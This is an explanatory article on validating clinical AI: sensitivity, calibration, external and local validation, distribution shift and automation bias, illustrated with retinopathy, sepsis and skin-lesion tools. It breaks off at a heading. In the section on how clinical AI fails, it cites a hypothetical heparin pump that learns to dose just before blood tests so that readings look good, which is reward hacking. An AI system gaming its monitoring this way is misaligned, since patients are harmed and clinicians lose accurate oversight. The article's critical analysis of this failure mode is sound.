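# Testing clinical AI on new populations and degraded inputs, and designing it to assist clinicians

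## What clinical AI does, how it fails, and what "assistive" means

Clinical AI is software built by machine learning that informs or makes decisions about patients. Older decision-support programs follow rules written by experts, such as warning a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact. A machine-learning system learns from past examples, such as thousands of retinal photographs that specialists have graded, so its accuracy depends heavily on which examples its developers had. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200 medical AI algorithms since the first in 1995, and about 30 more reach the market each month, according to *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* (Ramanathan and Trayanova, 2026), a primer for heart-rhythm specialists.

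### Three examples

IDx-DR is an image classifier that primary care offices use to screen people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member takes four photographs of the patient's eyes, and one algorithm checks whether they are good enough. Another runs separate detectors for haemorrhages and other typical lesions, then combines their outputs into a single result, either more than mild disease or not. No one has to read the photographs, and patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist. The FDA authorised the system in 2018, based partly on the trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The affiliations listed in the paper include IDx, the company behind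 the product.

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record company Epic Systems, uses health records to score patients' risk of sepsis. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model computes a score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score above which staff receive an alert. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using that version in August 2025.

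OpenEvidence is a language model, a system trained on text to generate text. Clinicians type questions in ordinary English, such as which antibiotic suits a child with a penicillin allergy, and receive written answers that cite the medical literature. Physicians ask AI tools millions of questions every week, according to *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Jena, 2026).

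### Measuring performance

The retinopathy trial illustrates how the basic measures work. For each of 819 patients, the investigators compared IDx-DR's result with a reference answer from a specialist reading centre, whose graders worked from wider, stereoscopic photographs.

| Reference answer | IDx-DR: disease detected | IDx-DR: not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
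| No or mild retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 819 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. (The trial's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model, which for specificity also corrects for the deliberate recruitment of extra patients at higher risk.) A doctor interpreting a positive result also needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 173 of 238, or 73%.

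A risk score's sensitivity and specificity depend on where the hospital sets its alert threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the second Epic model, Wong and colleagues found AUCs from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

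A model with a respectable AUC can still raise many false alarms when the condition is rare. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases, the model flagged about 25 of them, along with about 163 of the 959 encounters without sepsis, so only 13% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. This is why Ramanathan and Trayanova tell cardiologists that sensitivity, specificity and AUC alone are not enough to judge whether a tool is useful.

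AUC also measures only ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should develop the condition. Halving every risk that a well-calibrated model produced would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged but make the predictions far too low. The first Epic model did poorly on both ranking and calibration in several outside tests. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases with the second model required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. A nurse who moved between the two would have to interpret the same score differently.

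None of these measures applies easily to a written answer, which can be mostly correct but dangerous because of what it omits. Evaluators of language models therefore ask clinicians to rate or compare answers, or they set questions with known answers. Jena had 149 physicians compare OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models on 620 real clinical questions. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence by 25 to 39 percentage points, depending on which quality of the answers they were judging, but the questions came from OpenEvidence's own platform, which may favour it. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) tested GPT-5 and three other models that newer ones have since replaced, using a benchmark of more than 20,000 questions. Accuracy was about 90% on questions drawn from clinical guidelines, but 50–60% on questions drawn from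 systematic reviews, where the evidence is often ambiguous.

A small study illustrates how an average can hide individual failures. In *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), eleven clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence about ten common clinical problems, stating where they worked. The clinicians, who were also the study's authors, rated 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but the list of possible diagnoses for a child with a fever in Kenya left out malaria.

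### From assistive to autonomous

The same prediction can carry very different risks depending on who sees it and what happens next. The best-known attempt to grade these risks is a classification of medical software from the American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the billing codes that US doctors use. The AMA introduced it in 2021, when the code set contained one AI service. By mid-2026 it had classified 43, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, and applicants had found it hard to tell the categories apart. The table gives the definitions in AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, as the CPT Editorial Panel revised them in May 2026.

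| Category | What the software produces | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no score, classification or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A new clinically meaningful measure, such as a risk score or index, with no conclusion | Uses the measure in managing the patient |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
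| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that starts automatically | Oversees results, usually over many actions, and may intervene |

By these definitions, a sepsis score is augmentative. The previous edition, AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), gave automated retinal imaging as its example of an autonomous service. The AMA also calls Level I software autonomous, although nothing happens until a doctor agrees. That makes sense for billing, where the question is how much of the interpretive work the software does. For patient safety, it is more useful to ask whether a clinician reviews the case before the output takes effect. From here on, "assistive" describes a system whose output goes to a clinician, who makes the decision, and "autonomous" describes one whose output takes effect without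 a clinician reviewing that case. The AMA's augmentative and Level I software are therefore assistive, Level III is autonomous, and Level II depends on whether a clinician uses the opportunity to review the case.

Whether a model is assistive or autonomous depends on how it is used, and the same model can be both. DERM, a British product, classifies photographs of skin lesions that a family doctor has referred as possible cancer. NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service on what to adopt, explains in *The technologies* that a hospital can run DERM as an automated tool or have a clinician give a second read. In automated use, a patient whose lesion DERM labels benign leaves the urgent cancer pathway with a letter of advice, and no dermatologist sees the photographs. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. So within a single clinic, automated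 DERM is autonomous for benign results and assistive for suspicious ones. While evidence on DERM is still accumulating, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* also asks for a clinician's review for people with black or brown skin.

This asymmetry affects which mistakes people are likely to find. In the retinopathy trial, IDx-DR wrongly flagged 65 people and wrongly cleared 25. In ordinary use, the 65 would go to an eye specialist, who would correct the error. The 25 would go home, and no clinician would be placed to notice the mistake, although it is the more harmful kind. The trial is somewhat reassuring about them because the system flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and patients with mild disease or none should return for a yearly check.

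### How clinical AI fails

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives a widely applicable list of eleven ways such errors arise. It builds on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others about how autonomous learning systems can go wrong, and adds problems that already affect simpler medical software. Challen and colleagues sorted the eleven issues into three groups by when they expected each to matter. The long-term group applies to systems that act on their own and keep learning. For example, an automated pump for the blood thinner heparin might learn to give a pulse of the drug just before each blood test, which would produce good readings even though the patient's clotting was poorly controlled. IDx-DR and DERM are autonomous but do not learn in use, so they do not raise that problem. Three issues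 from the nearer-term groups most directly affect whether anyone notices a mistake.

**Distribution shift** (Challen and colleagues write "distributional shift") is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. A new machine can cause it. One system for reading retinal scans worked well on images from one manufacturer's scanner but badly on images from another's until its developers added a correction. The shift can also happen gradually. In another study, a model for predicting acute kidney injury raised more and more false alarms as the condition became less common at the hospitals studied. Doctors tend to slow down in unfamiliar situations, but a machine-learning system may fail to detect the change and keep making wrong predictions as confidently as before.

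A system has an **unsafe failure mode** if it gives an answer when it has too little information or confidence to justify one. For example, a program might report a low risk of disease because half the blood results are missing, and the clinician who reads "low risk" cannot tell that they were missing. The safe alternative is abstention, in which the system gives no output and passes the case to a clinician. IDx-DR abstains when photographs are poor. In the trial, it returned "insufficient image quality" for 33 of 852 patients, and 10 of them turned out to have the disease, so a default of "not detected" would have missed those 10.

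**Automation complacency** is a decline in people's vigilance when they use an automated system. It is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking for oneself. Challen and colleagues cite evidence that this bias is strongest when the machine reports that a case is normal. People are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are near the end of a shift. Many hospital doctors work in these conditions, but experiments are needed to measure how often they miss errors as a result.

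Each of these would do limited harm without the other two. If a model abstains on an unfamiliar case, a doctor can take over, and a confident wrong answer given to an alert doctor may only waste a minute. The danger comes when all three combine, as Challen and colleagues describe for a skin cancer tool. After months of correct answers, the tool meets a kind of lesion that its training data did not contain and reports a low risk of malignancy with no sign of doubt. The clinician, who is busy and has learned to trust it, stops considering alternatives. Greater accuracy does not clearly help, because a long run of correct answers is part of what lowers the clinician's guard. The missing malaria in Kenya could cause harm in the same way. A doctor who has practised there for years would think of malaria unprompted, but a newly arrived one might not, and nothing in an answer with a tidy list of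 references would show that anything was missing.

Challen and colleagues turned their near-term issues into questions for hospital safety staff and developers. The ones that bear on this sequence are, in paraphrase:

- Have the developers tested the system in varied places, on varied record software and in varied populations?
- Is the hospital using it for the same diagnostic task that it was trained for?
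- Who will monitor and maintain it as disease patterns change?
- Can it recognise an input unlike its training data and lower its confidence accordingly?
- Does it produce an estimate of confidence at all, and how does that estimate reach the clinician in a way that discourages automation bias?

These are good questions to ask a vendor, but they don't define a passing answer, and none covers what a clinician should do after spotting a mistake.

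### The argument for assistive design

That gap matters because of an argument about the limits of testing. In its barest form it has four steps.

1. Tests cannot cover every case. Any test uses a finite number of patients, from particular places, machines and years, and medicine goes on changing after the test ends.
2. A system that has passed its tests will therefore still make some errors that nobody has discovered, and those errors will reach patients unless someone notices them.
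3. Noticing an error takes a person who sees the case, has the knowledge and time to recognise that the output is wrong, and has somewhere to report it. An accurate model does not supply any of this by itself.
4. Developers and hospitals must therefore design in the means of noticing and reporting errors.

Many people go further and conclude that the system should be assistive, since a clinician who reviews every output is the obvious person to notice its errors. In *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, a follow-up to the framework, lead author Challen (2019) accepted that machine-learning systems will inevitably make mistakes and observed that the field generally assumes a clinician will take over when they do. But he warned that doctors who train alongside such systems may never develop the skill to oversee them. This further conclusion is the disputed one, because it holds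 only if clinicians catch enough errors, and introduce few enough of their own, to do better than an autonomous system under regular audit.

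## How to test a model on a new population

The argument for assistive design begins with the fact that tests cannot cover every case. Some tests cover far more than others, though, and both narrow and broad ones can be called "validation". Machine-learning engineers often use the word for tuning a model on part of their own data. In medicine, it usually means showing that a finished product works for its intended use. *Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals for machine-learning articles from 2010 to 2023. Only 3.7% mentioned external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a population or setting that its developers did not use to build it. The search covered titles, abstracts and keywords, so it would have missed tests described only in the body of an article.

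### The main test designs

The table lists the designs roughly in order of how much a hospital considering the model can learn from them.

| Design | Data for the test | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Patients from the same source as the development data | The model works for more patients of the same kind |
| Temporal validation | Patients from the same hospitals in a different period, usually a later one | The model still works there despite changes in patients and care |
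| Geographic validation | Patients from other hospitals, regions or countries | The model works in those places |
| Internal-external validation | Each site in turn, with a model built on all the other sites | Models built this way carry over to similar sites, with a known spread in performance |
| Local validation | Current patients at the hospital that will use the model | The model works there now |

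**Internal validation** corrects for the inflated performance that developers see when they score a model on the same patients they used to build it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured this inflation using data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients. They built models to predict death from four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. A model built on all the data had an AUC of 0.815. Models built on small samples, starting at 200 patients, had AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1 when scored on those same patients.

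Developers usually set aside a random part of the data, often 30%, for testing. Collins and colleagues generally advise against this. In a small dataset, it leaves too few patients for both building and testing. In a very large one, it adds nothing, because testing a model on the patients used to build it overstates its performance very little. A developer who dislikes the result can also split the data again. Collins and colleagues accept that splitting may be necessary when a model takes too much computing to rebuild many times, but only if both parts are very large. Otherwise they prefer bootstrapping, in which developers draw a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with some patients appearing several times and others not at all. The developers rebuild the model on that sample and compare its AUC there with its AUC in the original patients. The difference estimates how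 much the original model's AUC is overstated. After about 500 repetitions, the developers subtract the average difference from the original model's AUC.

No internal method can expose a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a deep-learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 in a random test set. When the investigators matched fracture and non-fracture images on patient characteristics such as age and sex, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from clues about how the hospital handled the patient. The random test set contained the same clues, so testing on it could not reveal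 the problem.

**Temporal validation** can show whether a model has become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, nearly three times too high. The AUC did not steadily decline, so anyone who tracked only that measure would have missed the change. Collins and colleagues see little point in developers holding back one period for such a test while they are still building a model. Developers would have to build the model on data from outdated care if they held back the latest patients, or test it on such data if they held back the earliest. Temporal validation makes more sense for a model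 that already exists.

Most people mean **geographic validation** when they speak of external validation. Its weakness is that researchers tend to test wherever data are already available, and the patients there may not resemble those the model will serve. For example, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, warn against relying on UK Biobank, a research cohort that recruited only people aged 40 to 69. A good result there would not show how well the model performs in younger or older patients.

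**Internal-external validation** uses data from several sites. Developers leave out one site, build the model on the rest, test it on the omitted site, and repeat this for each site. They then build the final model on all the data. The developers of ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts which covid-19 inpatients will deteriorate, did this across eight regions of England, Scotland and Wales. Collins and colleagues report that the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. Because the final model is built on data from every site, these results are evidence about the method of building it, not a direct test of the final model at an unseen site. The eight regions also share much the same health system, so the similar AUCs are weak evidence of how the model would perform in another country's hospitals.

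**Local validation** should run the data through the hospital's own equipment and software. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* explains how the College of American Pathologists distinguishes verification from validation. Verification is a technical check on curated data under controlled conditions. Validation tests the laboratory's whole process on real patients' specimens, including its staining methods, scanner and image compression, and a model that passes verification can still fail it.

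### Why performance changes when the model does not

A model can produce exactly the same output for the same input everywhere and still perform very differently from one hospital to the next.

One cause is case mix, the make-up of the patient group. Ranking patients by risk is harder when they resemble each other. A model that relies heavily on age can easily rank a mixture of 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds, but age doesn't help on a ward where everyone is 80. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The models' median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data from clinical trials, which often enrol similar patients. After the investigators adjusted for this similarity, the median was 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the difference in patients rather than from faults in the models.

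Prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, changes how likely a positive result is to be correct. Suppose two clinics each give 1,000 patients a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
| False positive results | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (about 16%) |

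The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A doctor at the first clinic can reasonably treat a positive result as probable disease, but a doctor at the second who follows up every positive result will investigate more than five healthy people for each sick one. Sensitivity and specificity also rarely stay fixed in practice, because a clinic with fewer cases often sees milder ones, which are harder to detect.

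Measurement also varies, because hospitals buy scanners and laboratory kits from different manufacturers and some inputs depend on a clinician's judgement. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours in which the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20%, depending on which clinician assessed them. The clinicians differed in how thoroughly they asked and in what they counted as hormonal therapy. Experts can also disagree on the reference answer. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they were unanimous on only 52. More careful measurement at a new hospital can even make a model perform worse, because the developers fitted its weights to less careful measurements.

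Finally, the relation between predictors and outcome may change, so that the same finding implies a different risk. Better treatment can cause this, and so can use of the model. Suppose a model correctly identifies patients at high risk of dying, and the staff respond with treatment that saves many of them. The next test will find fewer deaths than the model predicted, so the model will look badly calibrated despite its success.

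### Different patients or a model that does not transfer?

If the AUC drops at a new hospital, the patients there may be harder to tell apart, or the model's weights may be wrong for them. The distinction matters because only the latter is a reason to change the weights. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, offer a way to distinguish the two. They demonstrate it on a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein. The model adds up weights for eight findings to give a total called the linear predictor (LP):

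LP = −5.02 + 0.71 (male) + 0.76 (oral contraceptive) + 0.50 (cancer) + 0.42 (recent surgery) + 0.67 (no leg trauma) + 0.53 (distended veins) + 1.15 (calf swollen by 3 cm or more) + 2.43 (abnormal D-dimer, a blood test for clotting)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−LP))

A man with a swollen calf, an abnormal D-dimer, no leg trauma and none of the other findings has an LP of −0.06 and therefore a predicted risk of 49%.

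Debray and colleagues start by measuring how different the new patients are. They pool the development patients with the new ones and fit a second model, the membership model, which uses the original predictors and the outcome to predict which group each patient came from. If the membership model's AUC is close to 0.5, the two groups are nearly indistinguishable, and the test can only show reproducibility, meaning that the original model works again on the same kind of patient. If it is higher, the test assesses transportability, meaning whether the original model works on a different kind of patient. They also compare the original model's linear predictor (LP) in the two groups. If the LP is more spread out among the new patients, those patients are more varied and the original model's AUC should rise.

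The next step is to measure performance, including calibration. Here, logit(p) means ln[p / (1 − p)], which turns a risk back into the scale of the LP. Researchers fit two equations to the new patients:

logit(actual risk) = a + LP

logit(actual risk) = a′ + b × LP

In the upper equation, a is the **calibration-in-the-large**. It is 0 when predictions are right on average, negative when they are too high and positive when they are too low. In the lower equation, b is the **calibration slope**, ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, often because the model has fitted noise in its development data. For instance, if a′ were 0 and b were 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of 25%. A slope above 1 means that predictions are too close together.

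Debray and colleagues tested the thrombosis model on three new sets of patients.

| | Development | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| With thrombosis | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUC of membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUC of thrombosis model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
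| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

The last step is to read the two sets of results together. Study 1 was an external validation by the usual definition, but its patients were so similar to the original ones that a decent AUC is little evidence of how the model would perform in other settings. Studies 2 and 3 were harder tests. The AUC rose in both, but the LP was also more spread out, which made the patients easier to rank, so the rise doesn't show that the model had improved. Debray and colleagues conclude that the model transfers reasonably well, although its predictions in Study 3 were too low. They suspect that it lacks an important predictor, and patients who reach secondary care may differ in ways that the eight findings don't capture. If the AUC had fallen while the spread stayed the same or grew, the most likely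 explanation would have been that the weights were wrong for the new patients.

The method works best with patient-level data from the model's development, which a company may not share. Debray and colleagues therefore want developers to publish at least the mean and standard deviation of the LP, so that an outside hospital can make a rough comparison.

### Repairing calibration

If only the calibration-in-the-large is off, adding a to every patient's LP corrects it by changing the model's intercept. In Study 1, this means subtracting 0.52. The man with the swollen calf then has an LP of −0.58, and his predicted risk falls from 49% to 36%. If the slope is off too, the new LP is a′ + b × LP, which makes predictions less extreme when b is below 1 and more extreme when it is above 1. Debray and colleagues recommend this fuller correction for Study 3.

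Both repairs leave patients in the same order, so they cannot improve the AUC. When individual weights are wrong, researchers have to re-estimate them or add predictors. That takes more data and produces something close to a new model, which needs its own tests.

Reporting only the ratio of observed to expected events, or only the calibration slope, can mislead. Riley and colleagues built a model of death after a heart attack on 2,188 patients and tested it on 38,642 others. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.01, which is almost perfect. But the slope was 0.72, because the model overestimated the risk for patients it gave more than a 20% chance of dying. Their model of breast cancer recurrence had a slope close to 1, but recurrences were 27% more frequent than predicted. Riley and colleagues recommend plotting a smooth curve of actual against predicted risk, which shows the levels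 of risk at which the predictions are wrong. In the heart attack example, the errors were largest above a predicted risk of 30%. The model could still be useful without adjustment if doctors would change treatment at a risk of 5 to 10%, where its calibration was very good.

### How many patients a test needs

A test with few patients can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) describes 100 simulated tests of the ISARIC 4C covid-19 model, each with 100 patients. The model's predicted risks were exactly right by design, but for patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the actual risk appeared to be anywhere from about 60% to 100%, depending on the test.

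An older rule of thumb, from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman's *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2015), is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues replace this rule with a calculation for each model. Researchers state the prevalence, AUC, calibration and spread of predictions they expect, and how narrow they want the confidence interval for each measure to be. The calculation gives the number of patients needed for each measure, and the largest of these is the sample size the study needs.

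For the covid-19 model, with 43% of patients expected to deteriorate, 347 patients would be enough to estimate the AUC and 423 to compare observed with expected cases. Estimating the calibration slope would take 949, of whom 408 would be expected to deteriorate. The rule of thumb would have given only 233 patients, or 466 in its stricter version. A study large enough to estimate the AUC can therefore be much too small to check calibration. Narrowing the confidence interval for the slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients, and Riley and colleagues doubt that the small gain would justify the cost.

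Rare conditions need far larger studies. At Michigan's sepsis rate of about 4% of encounters, collecting even 100 cases would take about 2,400 encounters.

### Subgroups and sites

A model can work well overall but badly for a particular group of patients, so Collins and colleagues want researchers to report performance by sex, ethnic group and other important characteristics. They cite a test of the Framingham score, a widely used predictor of heart disease, in which the score overestimated risk in men of every age.

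Subgroup results need confidence intervals because the subgroups are often very small. Suppose a test includes 20 people from a minority group who have the disease, and the system detects 18 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 detected out of 200, the interval would be about 85% to 93%. A developer who reports "no significant difference" based on the sample of 20 has not shown that the system works equally well for that group, because the sample is too small to tell.

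Averages across hospitals can also mislead, because a model that is well calibrated on average may be badly calibrated for one hospital's patients. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* describes a model for patients with bleeding around the brain, which the researchers tested on one group of patients after another. The average calibration-in-the-large was −0.06, which is almost perfect. In one group it was −1.40, so a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to an actual risk of about 20%.

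Researchers can express this variation as a prediction interval, the range within which performance at a new site will probably fall. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts deaths from covid-19, tested in 24 cohorts covering 16 countries. On average, 0.65 deaths occurred for every one predicted, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. The number of deaths at a new hospital would therefore probably be between about a quarter of the number predicted and nearly twice that number. The average is of little use to a hospital that doesn't know where it falls in that range, and it can find out only by testing the model there.

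### Is any model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is truly validated. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so each test covers only one setting in one period. They object to papers that declare a model "validated" because its AUC at one other hospital passed 0.7 or 0.8, cut-offs with no scientific basis. They also question some journals' requirement that every paper introducing a model include an external validation, since authors can meet it by picking one setting where the result happens to be good.

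Taken literally, the claim is too strong to guide a decision, because no amount of testing could satisfy it. Van Calster and colleagues accept, however, that good results from tens of varied sites with recent data would be reassuring, though they would not guarantee good results at the next site. They recommend testing in many settings, followed by a local test before use and monitoring afterwards. A description of a model as "validated" should therefore state where and when it was tested.

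In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that external validation rests on a mistaken hope that one fixed model will work everywhere. Many models use operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care as well as how ill the patient is. They write that if a readmission prediction model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They note that Epic responded to criticism of its first sepsis model by announcing that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients, which amounts to giving up on a universal version.

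Under their proposal, a hospital would first test a model on its own past records. It would then run the model in silent mode, in which clinicians don't see the model's predictions for current patients, and staff later compare those predictions with what happened. The hospital would use the data from this period to fine-tune the model before clinicians began using it, and would repeat the tests at intervals for as long as the model was in use.

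This answers the objection that external test data rarely resemble the patients who matter. It also catches the kind of ageing that affected EuroSCORE. Youssef and colleagues add that local testing can show whether the model is useful, which depends on what the hospital's clinicians do with its output. Only tests during live use can show this, because clinicians don't see the predictions in silent mode.

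The greater difficulty is cost, which Youssef and colleagues do not estimate. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection* reports that updating models for detecting infections after surgery with local data significantly improved their AUC at two academic hospitals. But it warns that this requires many patient records, laborious data collection and cleaning, and then monitoring at each site. Many hospitals do not do even basic checks. Of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias, according to figures cited in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to do so than well-resourced ones. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, identifies shortages of technical staff,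 infrastructure and funding, and too few patients to evaluate complex models.

Even with enough money, a small hospital may have too few patients to test a model well. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and the same rate of sepsis as Michigan would see about 82 cases annually. Collecting 100 cases would take over a year, and 200 nearly two and a half. By then, the earliest cases might no longer reflect current care, so the test could not be both recent and precise. Youssef and colleagues may be right that even a small amount of local data can be valuable for adapting a model, but adjusting one to 20 or 30 cases could easily make it worse, and the hospital would have too few further cases to notice.

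External validation is still necessary for such a hospital. Tests at many similar hospitals can rule out poor models before anyone buys them, and can show how much performance tends to vary. The hospital can then test only whether predictions are too high or too low on average, which is the question it has the best chance of answering. In the covid-19 example, that took fewer than half as many patients as estimating the slope. Small hospitals could also pool their data, if their patients and equipment are alike, or work with an academic centre that has the staff to run the analysis, as the rural review suggests. Clinicians' reports of errors can add to what these tests find, but a small hospital will also have few such reports.

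## What happens when models meet new populations

A hospital that cannot run a full local test has to rely on results from elsewhere. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviews such results for software that had regulatory approval or was already in clinical use. It covers 171 studies published up to January 2024, with 209,772 patients. Most of the models read scans or other diagnostic tests. Studies that also tested clinicians gave them the same cases as the model.

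| Where the study tested the model | Accuracy of AI | Accuracy of clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% |
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |

The models were significantly more accurate than clinicians in their home region but not outside it. The difference of almost nine percentage points between the models' accuracy in the two lower rows (82.9% and 74.1%) does not measure how much a typical model loses when it moves, because Chen and colleagues did not follow any single model from one region to another. The rows describe different studies, with different models and diseases, and they did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Some studies must also belong to neither row, because the clinicians' overall average is higher than their average in either. The clinicians' accuracy differed by only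 one point between the rows, so the cases outside the home region were not obviously harder for people. This is weak evidence that the models really did lose accuracy.

In lower-middle-income countries, the models averaged 76.7% and the clinicians 82.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues describe this as parity and suggest that such models could still be valuable where specialists are scarce. But only about eight studies came from those countries, too few to rule out that the models perform much worse than clinicians there.

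### The same model at a new hospital

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) covers 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict death, sepsis or other deterioration in intensive care. In 84 of them, researchers tested a model at a hospital that did not contribute to its development. The AUC at the new hospital was lower by an average of 0.037 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). A model that ranked 85 of every 100 pairs of patients correctly where it was developed would therefore rank about 81 correctly at the new hospital.

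Results varied widely around the average. The AUC fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies, and by 0.391 in the worst case. In 5.5% of studies it rose by more than 0.05, probably because the new patients were easier to tell apart.

Some of the average fall may come from how the reviewers chose the starting figures. When a study reported several algorithms, they recorded the one that had performed best on the original population, and the best score in such a comparison is usually inflated a little by chance. The review could also have missed some losses, because the reviewers could analyse only AUC, which can miss serious problems. For example, *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts deaths among patients in neurological intensive care. It had a decent AUC of 0.801 in a second database, but 69.7% of the patients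 it flagged there survived to leave hospital, so a doctor who treated the flag as a reason to limit treatment would usually have been wrong.

The new hospitals were also not very varied. Of the 84 studies, 70 used MIMIC or eICU, two public collections of US intensive-care records, and 36 used no other data. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a model moves from the United States to a country like Vietnam or Nigeria.

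External tests are becoming more common in intensive care, rising from 7% of studies published in 2018 to 24% of those published in 2022. Reviewers of oncology prediction models published in June and July 2023 found external validations in 89 of 287 studies (31%), but they used a looser definition. In 32 of the 89, the researchers had simply divided their own data by period or place. Nearly all the tests came from papers that also introduced the model, and only three of the 287 studies set out purely to test an existing one. Although 31 of the 89 used data grouped into clusters such as hospitals, none examined whether performance varied between clusters.

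### Patients missing from the tests

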